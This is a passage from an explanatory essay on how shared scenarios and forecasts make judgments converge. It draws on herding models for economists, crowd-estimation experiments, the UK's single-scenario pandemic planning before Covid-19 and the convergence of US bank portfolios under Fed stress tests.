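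19.5 / (59.5 + 19.5) = 24.7%

About one cascade in four is wrong, and additional followers don't make a cascade more likely to be right, because they add no evidence. If 21 people each voted on their own evidence without hearing the others, the majority would be right about 97% of the time.

*Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021) explains that a cascade is also easy to break. Suppose a public report that is right 70% of the time now points to growth. The odds of a recession fall from about 3:1 to about 1.3:1, and the next person whose own evidence points to growth will forecast growth. Real people break cascades even without such news. In laboratory sequences of 40 people, the theory predicts a lasting cascade almost every time, but only 8 of 116 sequences produced one.

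The cascade model fits growth forecasts less well than yes-or-no calls. An economist who publishes 1.3% when everyone else is at 2% reveals some of her evidence, and the next economist can use it. Cascades are more plausible when people see only what others chose. For example, a ministry may hear that two others have adopted the GO-Science scenarios without learning anything about how carefully either checked them.

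### Why being wrong in company can be safer

David Scharfstein and Jeremy Stein published a different explanation in 1990. In their model, people copy others to protect their reputations, even when their own evidence is good.

A small example shows how this works. Suppose half of all economists are able and half are not, and nobody knows who is which, including the economists themselves. The able ones all pick up the same evidence, which is right 70% of the time. The others pick up noise, which is right half the time. An employer who assumes that two economists reported honestly can compare their calls with the outcome and work out how likely one of them, Ana, is to be able:

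| Ana's call | Her colleague's call | Chance that Ana is able |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 64% |
| Wrong | Wrong | 53% |
| Right | Wrong | 47% |
| Wrong | Right | 20% |

Two able economists would always agree, so if two economists disagree, at least one of them is picking up noise. In this example, Ana's reputation even suffers more if she is right and the other economist is wrong than if both are wrong.

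Suppose the colleague has already predicted growth, while Ana's evidence points to a recession. If growth comes, she looks 64% likely to be able if she agreed and 20% if she dissented. If a recession comes, she looks 53% likely to be able if she agreed and 47% if she dissented. She does better by agreeing in either case. An employer who realised this would learn less from her agreement, but might still take a lone dissent as a sign of noise.

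This incentive depends on able economists making the same mistakes. If their errors were unrelated, the employer could ignore the colleague's forecast when judging Ana. The employer would put the chance that she is able at 58% if she was right and 38% if she was wrong, so she would do best to forecast whatever she thought most likely.

Concern for reputation can also make economists' forecasts diverge. If newspapers celebrate the one economist who predicted the crash and forget the many whose bold forecasts were wrong, a little-known forecaster has a reason to make an unusual forecast.

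Data on economic booms cast some doubt on the idea that economists miss recessions mainly because they fear embarrassment. An and colleagues found that economists missed booms in much the same way. Even in December of a boom year, their growth forecasts were about 1.5 percentage points too low. An and colleagues took this as some support for the view that economists lack information rather than incentives to forecast accurately.

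### Telling copying from shared information

Similar forecasts are weak evidence of copying, since economists working independently would still read the same employment figures. Bernhardt, Campello and Kutsoati (2006), in *Who herds?*, devised a test based on the direction of forecasters' errors instead. The test works because an honest forecast should turn out too high about as often as too low.

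Suppose the consensus for growth is 2% and Ana's honest estimate is 3%. Actual growth follows a bell curve around her estimate, with a standard deviation of one percentage point. What she publishes determines how often she is too high:

| Ana publishes | Her behaviour | Chance that her forecast is too high |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | Herds towards the consensus | 31% |
| 3% | Reports her honest estimate | 50% |
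| 3.5% | Exaggerates her difference from the consensus | 69% |

Researchers can't observe a forecaster's honest estimate, but they can collect thousands of forecasts. They calculate how often forecasts above the consensus were too high and how often forecasts below it were too low, then average the two percentages. A result under 50% suggests herding, and one over 50% suggests exaggeration.

The test distinguishes copying from shared data. If all economists use the same data, their honest estimates will be similar, but each is still too high only about half the time. The averaging also accounts for shocks that nobody foresaw. In a surprise recession, every forecast is too high, so 100% of the forecasts above the consensus are too high and 0% of those below it are too low, which averages to 50%.

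Bernhardt and colleagues tested financial analysts' forecasts of company earnings and found that the analysts exaggerated their differences from the consensus, the opposite of herding. Pierdzioch, Ruelke and Stadtmann used the same test on forecasts of housing starts and also found exaggeration.

But the test can be wrong. Suppose the best available estimate is 2% for everyone, and Ana publishes 2.5% because of a quirk in her model. She will be too high about 69% of the time, as if she had exaggerated on purpose. Clements (2018), in *Do macro-forecasters herd?*, showed that several tests can give false results when forecasts contain this kind of noise or when economists update their information only occasionally. Clements suspects that noise is common in forecasts of whole economies, because it is hard to see what private information an economist would have about national output.

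Clements examined forecasts of inflation and output growth from an American survey between 1981 and 2013 and found little evidence of herding or exaggeration. However, the survey publishes individual forecasts without names, which removes much of the forecasters' reason to protect their reputations. Bank economists who publish under their own names may behave differently.

Some studies find herding. In *Do Analysts Herd?*, Jegadeesh and Kim (2010) studied analysts' recommendations to buy or sell shares. Share prices moved more when an analyst's new recommendation moved away from the consensus than when it moved toward it, which suggests that investors expect analysts to herd and give less weight to their agreement. Analysts at larger brokerages were more likely to herd.

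*Do financial analysts herd* also examined earnings forecasts, but with a different test. In its model, as the number of analysts grows, their forecasts move closer together if they want to match one another and spread apart if they want to stand out. The results pointed to a strong incentive to herd, contrary to those of the earlier test.

Economists' disagreement also grows in bad times. An and colleagues cite research by Dovern and colleagues, who found that growth forecasts differ significantly more in recession years. If economists huddled together when the danger was greatest, one would expect them to differ less. (Forecasts of advanced AI still differ by decades, so AI forecasters do not all huddle either.)

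Shared data and unforeseeable shocks probably explain most of the errors that forecasters share about recessions. Forecasters may add to these errors by copying one another, particularly where they can see who made each forecast and gain by agreeing.

### What people do with one another's estimates

Experiments can separate copying from shared information more cleanly, because the experimenter decides who sees what. In *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect* (2011), Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues put 144 students in Zurich into groups of 12 and asked each group six factual questions, such as how many murders Switzerland recorded in 2006. The students sat in separate cubicles, answered each question five times and earned money only for accuracy. Between attempts, they saw the group's average for two of the questions, all 12 answers for another two, and nothing for the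 remaining two.

When students could see other people's answers, their answers moved closer together and they became more confident, but the group's collective estimate did not improve significantly. The range of answers narrowed so that the true value lay nearer the edge of the range, and sometimes outside it.

One might conclude that the students did worse, but an identity that Lorenz and colleagues used implies something else. For any group,

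Average squared error of individuals = squared error of the group's average + spread

where the spread is the average squared distance of the estimates from the group's average. If the spread shrinks and the group's average stays put, the individuals must have become more accurate. Suppose four economists forecast growth, which turns out to be 1%:

| | Forecasts | Group's average | Spread | Squared error of the group's average | Average squared error of individuals |
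|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before they compare | −2%, 0%, 3%, 5% | 1.5% | 7.25 | 0.25 | 7.50 |
| After they compare | 1.2%, 1.4%, 1.6%, 1.8% | 1.5% | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.30 |

After comparing notes, all four economists are closer to the truth. But their forecasts no longer cover growth of 1%, so a finance minister who prepares for the full range would no longer be ready for it. This harms planners who use the range of opinion to decide what to prepare for, as people who use scenarios do.

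Joshua Becker, Devon Brackbill and Damon Centola ran a larger experiment in 2017, with 1,360 people, and found that sharing estimates could also improve the group's average. They put some participants in decentralised networks of 40, where everyone had the same number of contacts, and others in centralised networks, where one randomly chosen person had far more contacts than anyone else. Participants estimated quantities such as the number of sweets in a jar, saw the average of their contacts' answers, and revised twice. A control group revised without seeing anyone else's answers.

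In the decentralised networks, the typical individual's error fell by 23% and the error of the group's average fell by 10%, even though the standard deviation of the answers shrank by 43%. People who started closer to the truth tended to change their answers less, so they pulled the others towards them. The control groups' averages did not improve.

In the centralised networks, members followed the person in the middle. The error of the group's average fell by 43% when that person's estimate pulled the group towards the truth, and rose by 19% when it pulled the group away. A widely read scenario or consensus figure has a similar position, since many planners see it but its authors see few of their plans.

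Becker and colleagues argued that the Zurich groups were too small to reveal the improvement. But Becker later repeated the exercise with financial forecasts and found much the same result as in Zurich. Individuals became more accurate, while the group's average barely moved.

In *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022) reanalysed four experiments with 2,885 people and offered a way to reconcile such results. They concluded that no arrangement is best for every problem, because the best one depends on people's initial guesses. If a few people guess absurdly high, they pull a simple average far too high. A group that gives one member extra influence may then do better, because that member is unlikely to be one of the wild guessers. If the guesses roughly follow a bell curve, equal influence works better.

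### Recording judgments before people see the shared figure

Planners do not have to choose between independence and discussion if they do things in the right order. They can ask for everyone's own view first and let people compare notes afterwards:

1. Before circulating a forecast or scenario, the organiser asks each participant for an estimate, a range and the main reason for it.
2. Participants answer privately and anonymously, so that nobody gains by giving the safe answer.
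3. The organiser then shows them the shared figure, the full spread of answers and the reasons.
4. Participants revise their estimates, again in private.
5. The organiser reports both rounds. Planners can use the revised average as their best estimate and the original range to decide which futures to test.

This resembles the Delphi method, in which experts revise anonymous estimates over several rounds, but it keeps the first answers as a separate result.

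A field experiment supports collecting independent answers first. In *Harnessing the Wisdom of Crowds*, Da and Huang worked with a website where people forecast company earnings, and randomly restricted which users could see other people's forecasts. Users who saw other forecasts made better ones, but the average was more accurate when people forecast independently. Each user therefore had a reason to look at other people's forecasts, even though this made the average less accurate for the investors who relied on it.

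The procedure would take a government department little effort. Ten officials could each estimate, before and after reading the GO-Science scenarios, what share of their staff will use AI for most of their work by 2030. Suppose their answers range from 10% to 80% before reading and from 40% to 60% afterwards. The department would then know how much the scenarios had narrowed its expectations, and it could still test its plans against 10% and 80%. If several departments published their answers, they would also provide some of the missing evidence on whether shared scenarios make expectations more alike.

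Private answers cannot undo the influence of figures that everyone already knows, such as METR's, so the organiser should include people who have followed other evidence, such as hiring in their own sector. The procedure would also have done little to help predict most of the 148 recessions that the consensus missed if, as seems likely, hardly any of the economists had evidence that a recession was coming.

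## Planning for influenza before Covid-19 in the United Kingdom

When economists all miss a recession, it is usually hard to find out what anyone did because of their forecasts. British pandemic planning is much better documented. Before 2020, the governments of the United Kingdom, Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland all relied on the same influenza scenario and strategy. When a coronavirus arrived instead, they abandoned the strategy, and none of them had a testing and contact-tracing system that could expand quickly.

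Heather Hallett, a former judge, led a public inquiry that obtained the planning documents and took sworn evidence from ministers, officials and scientists. In the *Module 1 report*, Hallett (2024) concluded that the country had "prepared for the wrong pandemic". Much of her evidence supports this, but some of it points to underfunding and unfinished work that would also have caused problems in an influenza pandemic.

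### How officials chose the scenario

The Civil Contingencies Secretariat, a unit of the Cabinet Office, produced the national risk assessment, a classified document meant to guide emergency planning across the UK. It described each danger through a "reasonable worst-case scenario", a version of the event that was severe but still plausible. The method had four main steps:

1. Officials grouped similar risks and looked for one scenario to represent each group.
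2. They dropped risks that were too unlikely. In 2014 and 2016 the threshold was a 1 in 20,000 chance of happening within five years.
3. The responsible department, with advice from experts, described how the emergency would unfold and how many people it would harm.
4. Officials compared the risks by likelihood and impact.

For infectious diseases, this produced only two scenarios. In 2019 they looked like this:

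| | Influenza pandemic | Other new infectious disease |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 820,000 | 200 |
| Other people harmed | 32.8 million | 2,000 |
| Assumption about control | No allowance for countermeasures | Basic contact tracing controls it |

The Department of Health and Social Care based the second scenario entirely on SARS, a coronavirus disease that killed 774 people worldwide in 2002 and 2003. Its expert committee had advised in 2013 that an outbreak of a new disease was likely, but said it could not estimate the likelihood or impact more precisely. Officials therefore had no scenario between an outbreak that killed 200 people and a pandemic that killed 820,000. Covid-19 fell between the two. It spread as widely as pandemic influenza, and by June 2023 the UK had recorded about 225,000 deaths involving it, even with lockdowns and vaccines.

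Using one scenario also made the probabilities unclear. A briefing for Matt Hancock, who became health secretary in 2018, put the chance of an influenza pandemic at 3% a year, because there had been three in the twentieth century, and gave 750,000 deaths as the reasonable worst case. The 3% was the chance of any influenza pandemic, and one that killed 750,000 people would be much rarer. By the inquiry's rough figures, the three twentieth-century pandemics killed about 228,000, 37,500 and 5,000 people in the UK. A minister could easily misread the briefing as giving a 3% chance of 750,000 deaths. If officials had written several scenarios, they would have had to think about how likely each one was.

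### How it reached four governments

Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland run their own health policy and could have assessed the risk themselves. Scottish officials took the UK assessment and replaced its population figures with Scottish ones. The Welsh government relied on the UK assessment and had no national risk register of its own. Northern Ireland applied the UK method in 2009 and 2013 and did not update its assessment again before the pandemic.

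All four governments also adopted the *UK Influenza Pandemic Preparedness Strategy 2011*. The Department of Health intended it to be adaptable to other diseases, an idea that officials summed up as "ready for flu, ready for anything". Nobody updated it before Covid-19. A Pandemic Flu Readiness Board, set up in 2017, brought together the devolved governments and 14 UK departments, but considered only influenza. Its Welsh equivalent appears to have decided to do nothing until the UK board had revised the strategy.

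Most of the separate risk registers, boards, scientific committees and regular exercises took the influenza scenario as given, although from outside they looked like a system with many checks. Wendy Barclay, a virologist who sat on one of the committees, told the inquiry that she had made assumptions about what other groups were discussing but did not know.

A rough calculation shows what the copying could have cost. Suppose a government that assessed pandemics from scratch had a 30% chance of planning for a large coronavirus outbreak. If all four did so independently, the chance that at least one would plan for it is

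1 − 0.7⁴ = 76%

If three copy the first, it stays at 30%. The real loss was probably smaller, because four independent teams would still have consulted many of the same experts. Experts across the West ranked influenza as the greatest large-scale health threat.

International praise added to the false assurance. The 2019 Global Health Security Index ranked the UK second in the world overall and first for rapid response to an epidemic. Hallett argues that anyone who had asked what the UK was prepared for would have found that it was prepared only to carry out the 2011 strategy.

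### What the influenza plan left out

The strategy assumed that half the population would develop symptoms and that up to 2.5% of those people would die. For a population of 67 million, that gives

67 million × 0.5 × 0.025 = 837,500 deaths

The scenario was therefore not too mild. Its main weakness was that planners expected to manage these deaths and gave little thought to preventing them. Several missing capacities follow from what they assumed:

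- **Containment would fail.** The strategy called it almost certainly impossible to contain a new virus abroad or on arrival, so planners had little reason to build mass testing or contact tracing. Public Health England, the agency responsible for outbreaks, planned for a few hundred cases of a dangerous new disease. England's four new treatment centres for airborne diseases of this kind had eight beds between them.
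- **Nobody would need to quarantine thousands of people.** Health officials began to study how East Asian countries did this, but put the work on hold in 2016. It was still on hold in 2020.
- **Delaying the virus would achieve little.** The strategy did not count on local measures to buy time. Public Health England did propose emergency plans and quarantine facilities for ports, and the health department agreed in November 2019, too late to finish them.
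- **Healthy people would carry on as normal.** The strategy relied mostly on voluntary advice. It contained no plan for a national lockdown, and the Treasury had no plan for an economy in which people stayed at home for months. George Osborne, chancellor until 2016, said that nobody had thought such a policy possible until China adopted it.

Hancock told the inquiry that treating the spread as inevitable was a much bigger error than choosing influenza. Chris Whitty, England's chief medical officer, "half" agreed. He thought planners had given too little attention to stopping a pandemic, but that it was still sensible to have a plan for when everything else fails. If Hancock is right, a shared coronavirus scenario with the same assumption would have left most of the same gaps. But the two errors are hard to separate, because an influenza planner had better reasons to give up on containment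 than a coronavirus planner. Influenza usually passes from one person to the next faster than the first strains of Covid-19 did, which leaves less time to trace contacts.

The worst case may also have distracted the government once the pandemic began. According to Civil Service World's *Ministers sidestep ‘most important’ recommendation from first Covid Inquiry report*, Mark Sedwill, cabinet secretary at the time, told the inquiry that the government was slow to act because it focused on whether the worst case would occur and gave too little thought to what was likely to happen.

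### Narrow questions and groupthink

Scientific committees mostly answered the questions the health department set. The chair of the vaccination committee said that, as far as he knew, nobody had asked it about pandemics other than influenza, although it had the expertise. Barclay's committee had too many official tasks to have time for unexpected viruses. The advice came mainly from biomedical scientists, with little from economists or people who study the social effects of restrictions.

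At least nine witnesses blamed groupthink, which Hallett defines as a tendency of people in a group to think about the same things in the same way. She agreed that it was partly responsible. In her view, the Cabinet Office, the health department and the devolved governments had wrongly agreed that the UK was well prepared and that preparing for influenza would be enough. She thought they had also failed to consider how well countermeasures might work.

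Jenny Harries, chief executive of the UK Health Security Agency, and Claas Kirchhelle, an expert witness on public health structures, rejected this explanation. Kirchhelle was struck by how well known the weaknesses had been before Covid-19. Some people did dissent, which is good evidence for their view. In October 2013 Mark Walport, the government's chief scientific adviser, wrote to the prime minister that the risk assessment should do more to drive prevention. He repeated the point to officials twice in 2014 and later said that he was "beginning to sound like a broken record".

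Walport voiced his opinion, unlike the forecasters in the herding models, who hide theirs to fit in. The more basic problems were that committees received narrow questions and officials could leave a good objection unanswered for years. Groupthink may help explain why officials felt little need to answer it.

### Whether the shared scenario caused the failure

A pandemic reaches the UK's four nations at almost the same time, so their plans might have failed together even if written separately. The nations also had other problems in common. In October 2016 more than 950 people took part in Exercise Cygnus, which simulated a severe influenza pandemic. The exercise showed that the UK could not cope even with the kind of pandemic it had planned for.

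By June 2020, the UK had still not finished implementing 14 of the exercise's 22 lessons. Preparations for leaving the European Union without a deal had taken staff away from pandemic work, and the UK readiness board did not meet for a year from November 2018. Hallett judged that the board would have missed its 2018 deadline even without the Brexit work. Northern Ireland had no functioning executive between 2017 and 2020.

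One way to separate these causes is to compare the capacities that influenza planning called for with those it did not:

| Capacity | Did influenza planning call for it? | Situation when Covid-19 arrived |
|---|---|---|
| Mass testing and contact tracing | No | Systems for small outbreaks only |
| Mass quarantine | No | Research on hold |
| Border measures | Very little | Plans for ports unfinished |
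| Protective equipment | Yes | National stockpile, but later local shortages |
| Draft emergency law | Yes | Completed |
| Extra capacity in hospitals and social care | Yes | Planning unfinished |

The scenario explains the first three rows well, because planners did not build what they expected to be useless. It cannot explain the last row, because a different scenario would not have supplied the missing nurses. Planners knew that an influenza pandemic would fill the hospitals, yet the health service still ran at full capacity every winter.

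Even for testing and quarantine, the influenza scenario was probably not the only cause of poor preparation. In February 2016, officials held Exercise Alice, which simulated an outbreak of MERS, another coronavirus disease. It produced 12 actions, including a plan to scale up testing and a briefing on South Korea's experience. The health department did not assign the actions to anyone, and officials never wrote the briefing. They had a second scenario but mostly ignored its lessons. Hallett's explanation is that they classed such diseases as small outbreaks and never asked what would happen if one grew. That seems plausible, but a shortage of staff could have caused the same neglect, and a mass testing system would have been expensive under any scenario.

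The assumption that the next pandemic would be influenza was also common outside the UK. Osborne said that, as far as he knew, no Western treasury had planned for a lockdown. If Scotland or Wales had written its own scenario, it might well have made the same mistake.

### What South Korea and Taiwan did differently

A traveller brought MERS to South Korea in 2015, and the authorities quarantined about 17,000 people. Afterwards the country added isolation beds and developed a network of public and private laboratories that could expand testing quickly. In January 2020 it used these to find and isolate people with Covid-19. Taiwan, which had learned similar lessons from SARS, expanded testing, made quarantine compulsory for people who might have been exposed, and restricted international travel early. The UK had only one confirmed case of SARS and no deaths from it.

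This is good evidence that containment could work for a while, at least for a coronavirus, but weaker evidence that a better scenario would have achieved it in the UK. Frightening outbreaks in South Korea and Taiwan had given planners there a different scenario, but had also given politicians a reason to fund the plans and the public a reason to cooperate. We can't tell from these two cases how much the scenario would have achieved without that experience.

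Geography helped too. Taiwan is an island and South Korea's only land border is closed, whereas Northern Ireland has an open border with the Republic of Ireland. The UK also entered the pandemic with high levels of heart disease, diabetes and obesity, which would have raised its death toll under any plan. Taiwan and South Korea are also well-known successes, so a fairer test would include everywhere that SARS or MERS hit hard, such as Canada and Saudi Arabia, and compare whether those places were generally better prepared than their neighbours.

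### Was influenza a reasonable priority?

Hallett accepts that influenza was and still is the largest predictable threat of its kind. Before 2020, SARS had infected about 8,100 people and MERS about 2,500, while influenza pandemics had repeatedly spread through most of the world. A planner with money for only one scenario would have been right to choose influenza.

She objects that planners excluded almost everything else. Her objection does not depend entirely on hindsight, because in 2018 the World Health Organization's list of research priorities included SARS, MERS and "Disease X", a placeholder for an unknown disease that might cause the next pandemic. Katharine Hammond, who ran the Civil Contingencies Secretariat, replied that it did not realistically have the capacity to write multiple pandemic scenarios, and that the system relied on adapting existing capabilities.

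Parts of the influenza plan were useful against Covid-19. Hallett praised the strategy's aim of balancing health against harm to society and the economy, and the stockpile of protective equipment also helped. Preparations for Brexit helped in some ways too, since they left the government with larger stocks of critical medicines and about 15,000 extra staff it could redeploy.

Hammond's objection about capacity is also less serious if planners do not write a full plan for every scenario. Patrick Vallance, the government's chief scientific adviser when the pandemic began, recommended building general capabilities instead. A few contrasting scenarios could be enough to identify these. For example, contact tracing would have helped against SARS, MERS and Ebola as well as Covid-19, and planners who had compared the first three might have noticed that they had no system for doing it on a large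 scale.

### Multiple scenarios and outside challenge

Hallett recommended that the four governments stop relying on single worst cases and assess a wider range of scenarios, as GO-Science now does for AI. She also recommended that they consider how to prevent an emergency, and that they reassess their strategy and hold a UK-wide pandemic exercise at least every three years. To challenge the assumptions behind this planning, she proposed using red teams regularly and creating an independent statutory body to advise on preparedness.

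A red team is a group of outsiders who look for faults in a plan by examining the evidence, questioning the assumptions and describing ways the plan could fail. Hallett wants red teams to include people who know little about the subject but are good at critical thinking, because they may ask questions that experts no longer think of. Something similar happened during Exercise Cygnus, when officials asked Jeremy Hunt, then health secretary, to approve emptying every intensive care bed in the country to save more lives overall. He refused, and officials wrote new procedures for making such decisions.

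Outsiders may still share the planners' assumptions, as a red team of influenza specialists probably would. Like forecasters, red team members should record their own views before they see the official scenario, by listing the pandemics that worry them. Walport's experience suggests also requiring a published reply to each objection.

The Cabinet Office began changing its method before Hallett reported. In the first external review of the national risk assessment, in 2021, the Royal Academy of Engineering recommended a range of scenarios for each risk. The 2022 edition included more general pandemic scenarios. Hallett welcomed these changes but considered the work unfinished.

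In January 2025 the UK government responded to Hallett's report, saying it had created a single Cabinet committee for resilience, brought "greater external challenge" into the risk assessment and designed a national programme of exercises. According to Civil Service World, it also agreed that planning should not rest on a single scenario. It was less definite about independent oversight. McFadden (2025), the minister responsible, said only, in a letter to Hallett that April, that a review would explain how the government would bring in further independent scrutiny.

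The UK government (2025) published a progress update in June, when it closed the recommendation on regular reports to Parliament but not the one on red teams. In November 2025 it launched a public dashboard, *UK Covid-19 Inquiry recommendations* (Cabinet Office, 2025), and redesigned it a year later. Covid-19 Bereaved Families for Justice UK has started its own tracker. In *Why we’ve launched the Covid Inquiry Recommendations Tracker*, the families explain that what matters to them is whether the inquiry leads to changes that prevent the same mistakes.

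A government could complete a recommendation and still depend on one scenario. A more direct check would be to test each of the four governments' current pandemic plans against influenza, a coronavirus and a disease that spreads by touch, and see which capacities it lacks in each case. If all four plans had the same gap, the next step would be to find out whether it came from the same document.

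## One stress scenario for all large US banks

Every year the Federal Reserve (the Fed), the US central bank, describes a severe recession and calculates what each large American bank would lose in it. The result helps determine how much money the bank can pay its shareholders, so a bank profits from holding loans that do well in the Fed's scenario. The four British governments, by contrast, adopted their shared influenza scenario more or less by choice and gained nothing by arranging their hospitals to suit it.

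The banks also give the Fed details of nearly all their large corporate loans, so researchers can measure whether the banks' portfolios have become more alike. Nobody has measured this for plans based on AI scenarios.

### From an imaginary recession to a capital requirement

A bank's capital is roughly what its shareholders would have left if the bank sold everything it owned and repaid its depositors and lenders. Losses reduce capital first, so a bank with more capital can survive a worse recession. Regulators set a minimum ratio of capital to risk-weighted assets, a total in which riskier assets count for more.

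Barr (2025), in *Preserving the Dynamism and Credibility of Stress Testing*, describes how the test adds to that minimum. Michael Barr is a Fed governor and used to lead its bank supervision. The main steps are:

1. The Fed writes a "severely adverse" scenario with figures for unemployment, house prices and other parts of the economy. Unemployment must peak at 10% or more.
2. Banks send the Fed detailed data on their loans and other assets.
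3. The Fed's own models turn the scenario into losses and income for each bank.
4. The Fed calculates how far each bank's capital ratio would fall.
5. It adds a year of planned dividends to that fall. The sum is the bank's stress capital buffer, which cannot be below 2.5%.

Suppose a bank has $100 billion of risk-weighted assets and $12 billion of capital, a ratio of 12%. In the test the ratio falls to 8.5%, and a year of dividends would cost another 0.5%. With the basic minimum of 4.5%, the bank needs

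4.5% + 3.5% + 0.5% = 8.5%

(The very largest banks also have a surcharge.) Suppose the Fed's models project a 12% loss on office loans and a 5% loss on factory loans. If the bank moves $10 billion from offices to factories, its projected losses fall by $700 million and its capital requirement drops to 7.8%. It can then pay out $700 million more, even if its own staff think the two kinds of loan are equally risky.

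In the late 2010s, some banks improved their results by buying "macro hedges", short-term contracts that would pay out in a deep recession like the one in the test. The contracts cost little because investors thought such a recession very unlikely, and they cut some banks' projected losses by billions of dollars. Barr argues that the hedges offered no credible protection, because renewing them would have become prohibitively expensive as a real recession began. Supervisors eventually dealt with the practice.

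### How one test pulls different banks together

A penalty on office loans makes banks more alike only if the banks with the most office loans cut back the most. If every bank cut the share of its money in office loans by five percentage points, the banks would differ as much as before.

The model in *The Impact of Regulatory Stress Tests on Bank Lending* (Bräuning and Fillat, 2020) has this property. Each bank has a target level of capital, and the cost of missing it grows with the square of the gap. The stress test makes banks care about missing the target in the Fed's scenario as well as in normal times.

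A simplified version with one kind of risky loan shows what follows. Let x be the share of office loans that a bank would choose without the test, t the share at which it would hit its capital target in the test, and λ the importance of the test relative to the bank's own preference. The bank then minimises (y − x)² + λ(y − t)², where y is the share it actually chooses, which gives

y = (x + λt) / (1 + λ)

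With t = 10% and λ = 0.25, a bank that wanted 40% in office loans chooses 34%, and one that wanted 20% chooses 18%. The gap between them shrinks from 20 percentage points to 16. The model assumes that banks adjust only to do better in the test, so the gap shrinks even if they don't copy each other, talk to each other or learn anything about the true risk of office loans.

*Stress Tests and Model Monoculture* (Rhee and Dogra, 2024) studies how the regulator's mistakes can also make banks converge. In its model, banks choose portfolios to avoid being misjudged. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the regulator wrongly fails a sound mortgage lender 5% of the time and a sound lender to biotechnology firms 20% of the time, because it understands mortgages better. If failing costs a bank $100 million, the expected cost of a wrongful failure is $5 million for the mortgage lender and $20 million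 for the biotechnology lender. A bank will therefore lend to biotechnology firms only if doing so earns it at least $15 million more than mortgages would. Every bank makes the same calculation, so even honest and well-run banks may crowd into mortgages.

The two theories suggest different remedies. If banks converge because they fear a mistake, the regulator can help by improving its model of the loans it understands badly. A better model would help less if banks converge because the test correctly identifies the riskiest loans, since every bank would still have a reason to avoid them.

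### How much the portfolios converged

Bräuning and Fillat (2019), in *Stress Testing Effects on Portfolio Similarities Among Large US Banks*, followed 19 banks that had taken the test since it began in its current form. They recorded what share of each bank's assets was in each category, such as retail loans or securities. For a pair of banks, they took the difference in each category, squared the differences, averaged them and took the square root. They then rescaled this distance d so that the most similar pair scored 1 and the least similar scored 0:

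Similarity = 1 − (d − smallest d) / (largest d − smallest d)

For example, if one bank's shares are 50%, 30% and 20% and another's are 30%, 30% and 40%, the distance between them is 16.3 points. If distances in the sample range from 5 to 25 points, the pair's similarity is 0.43.

Average similarity among tested banks rose by about 5% after 2011. It hardly changed among large banks that did not take the test, although the two groups had looked much alike before 2012. This comparison makes a general trend in banking a less likely explanation, but it does not fully isolate the test's effect, because the largest banks also came under other new rules in those years. The 5% is also hard to interpret because, as Bräuning and Fillat acknowledge, the measure's units have no obvious meaning.

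Details of the loans give a clearer picture:

| Type of loan | Became more similar | Did not |
|---|---|---|
| Corporate | By credit rating and region (almost 10%); by industry (less strongly) | By length of loan |
| Commercial property | By region, by loan size relative to property value, by income relative to property value | By credit rating, by type of property |

The Fed had told banks that its corporate loan model used the borrower's industry and the bank's own credit rating of the borrower. The strong convergence by rating fits the idea that banks were adjusting to this model. The convergence by region fits it less well, because the Fed's description didn't mention region.

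Better evidence comes from how banks changed their portfolios after a bad result. The Fed kept its models secret, so the results were partly a surprise. The banks whose capital fell most in the test tended to have unusual portfolios, which later became more like those of other banks, especially the banks that had done best. Banks changed their corporate lending in this way only if they did badly overall and corporate loans caused much of the damage. This is consistent with the test driving the change, although some banks with unusual portfolios might have drifted back towards the average anyway. Bad results had no similar effect on commercial property loans, perhaps because banks find these harder to sell.

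Customer demand could also have caused the convergence, for instance if borrowing grew fastest in one region. To rule this out, Bräuning and Fillat (2020) compared loans from different banks to the same borrower. Banks with poor results cut the kinds of loan that did badly in the test but did not increase the kinds that did well, so the convergence came largely from banks cutting the same kinds of loan. The cuts hurt some borrowers. Investment growth at firms that borrowed only from banks with poor results fell by 14 percentage points more than at comparable firms.

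The journal version, *The Impact of Regulatory Stress Tests on Banks' Portfolio Similarity* (Bräuning and Fillat, 2025), found the same rebalancing among assets that count equally towards ordinary capital requirements. Banks were therefore probably not responding only to those requirements.

Market prices give weaker evidence for the same conclusion. *United They Fall* reports a threefold rise in the pairwise correlation of bank equity returns. Bräuning and Fillat cite Fed research on credit default swaps, which insure lenders against a firm's default. The average correlation between changes in swap prices for 13 large financial firms rose from about 0.5 in 2010 to almost 0.8 in 2015. But swap prices also reflect the chance of a government rescue, which may be similar for all large banks. And the share prices of those 13 firms began to move more closely together long before the tests began,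 after Congress let banks open branches across state lines in 1994.

### More diversified banks in a more concentrated system

Bräuning and Fillat also found that the combined corporate loans of all the tested banks became more concentrated, even though the typical tested bank spread its own loans more widely than before.

They measured concentration by squaring the share of each kind of loan and adding up the squares. A bank with all its money in one kind of loan scores 1, and a bank with a third in each of three kinds scores 0.33. The table compares two invented systems of three equal-sized banks. In the first, each bank specialises in a different kind of loan. In the second, all three banks have moved to the same mix, which includes few office loans because these do badly in the test. A bank fails if it loses more than 8% of its loans.

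| | Three specialists | Three similar banks |
|---|---|---|
| Each bank's loans | 80% in its own specialty, 10% in each of the others | 50% factories, 30% farms, 20% offices |
| Each bank's concentration | 0.66 | 0.38 |
| Whole system's concentration | 0.33 | 0.38 |
| Failures if factory loans lose 20% | 1 | 3 |
| Failures if farm loans lose 20% | 1 | 0 |
| Failures if office loans lose 20% | 1 | 0 |

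Each bank has become more diversified, while the system has become more concentrated. The explanation is the identity that also applies to a group of forecasters:

Average concentration of the banks = concentration of the system + spread between the banks

The specialist banks' own concentration is 0.66, the sum of the system's concentration (0.33) and the spread between banks (0.33). When the banks become identical, the spread falls to zero. Their own concentration falls by less than 0.33, so the system's concentration must rise.

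If the three losses in the table are equally likely, one bank fails on average in either system. But the similar banks, like the ten plans that rested on one error, either all fail or all survive.

Real banks are much less similar than this. Bräuning and Fillat also point out that a more concentrated system is not necessarily riskier, because the banks might have concentrated on safer borrowers.

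### Why European banks may have behaved differently

*Gaming the test?*, a study of European banks, reports less similar portfolios among tested banks. This need not contradict the American results, because the European test gives banks different incentives.

The Fed uses its own models, so two banks with the same capital and the same assets get the same result. In the European Union's test, banks make most of the projections with their own models, following common rules, and supervisors check the work. The scenario also has separate figures for each country, so a Spanish bank and a Finnish bank may find that different loans do badly and may cut back in different areas. Whether banks appear to become more alike could also depend on the measure used, since they might become more alike in the riskiness of their borrowers but less alike in which countries they lend to.

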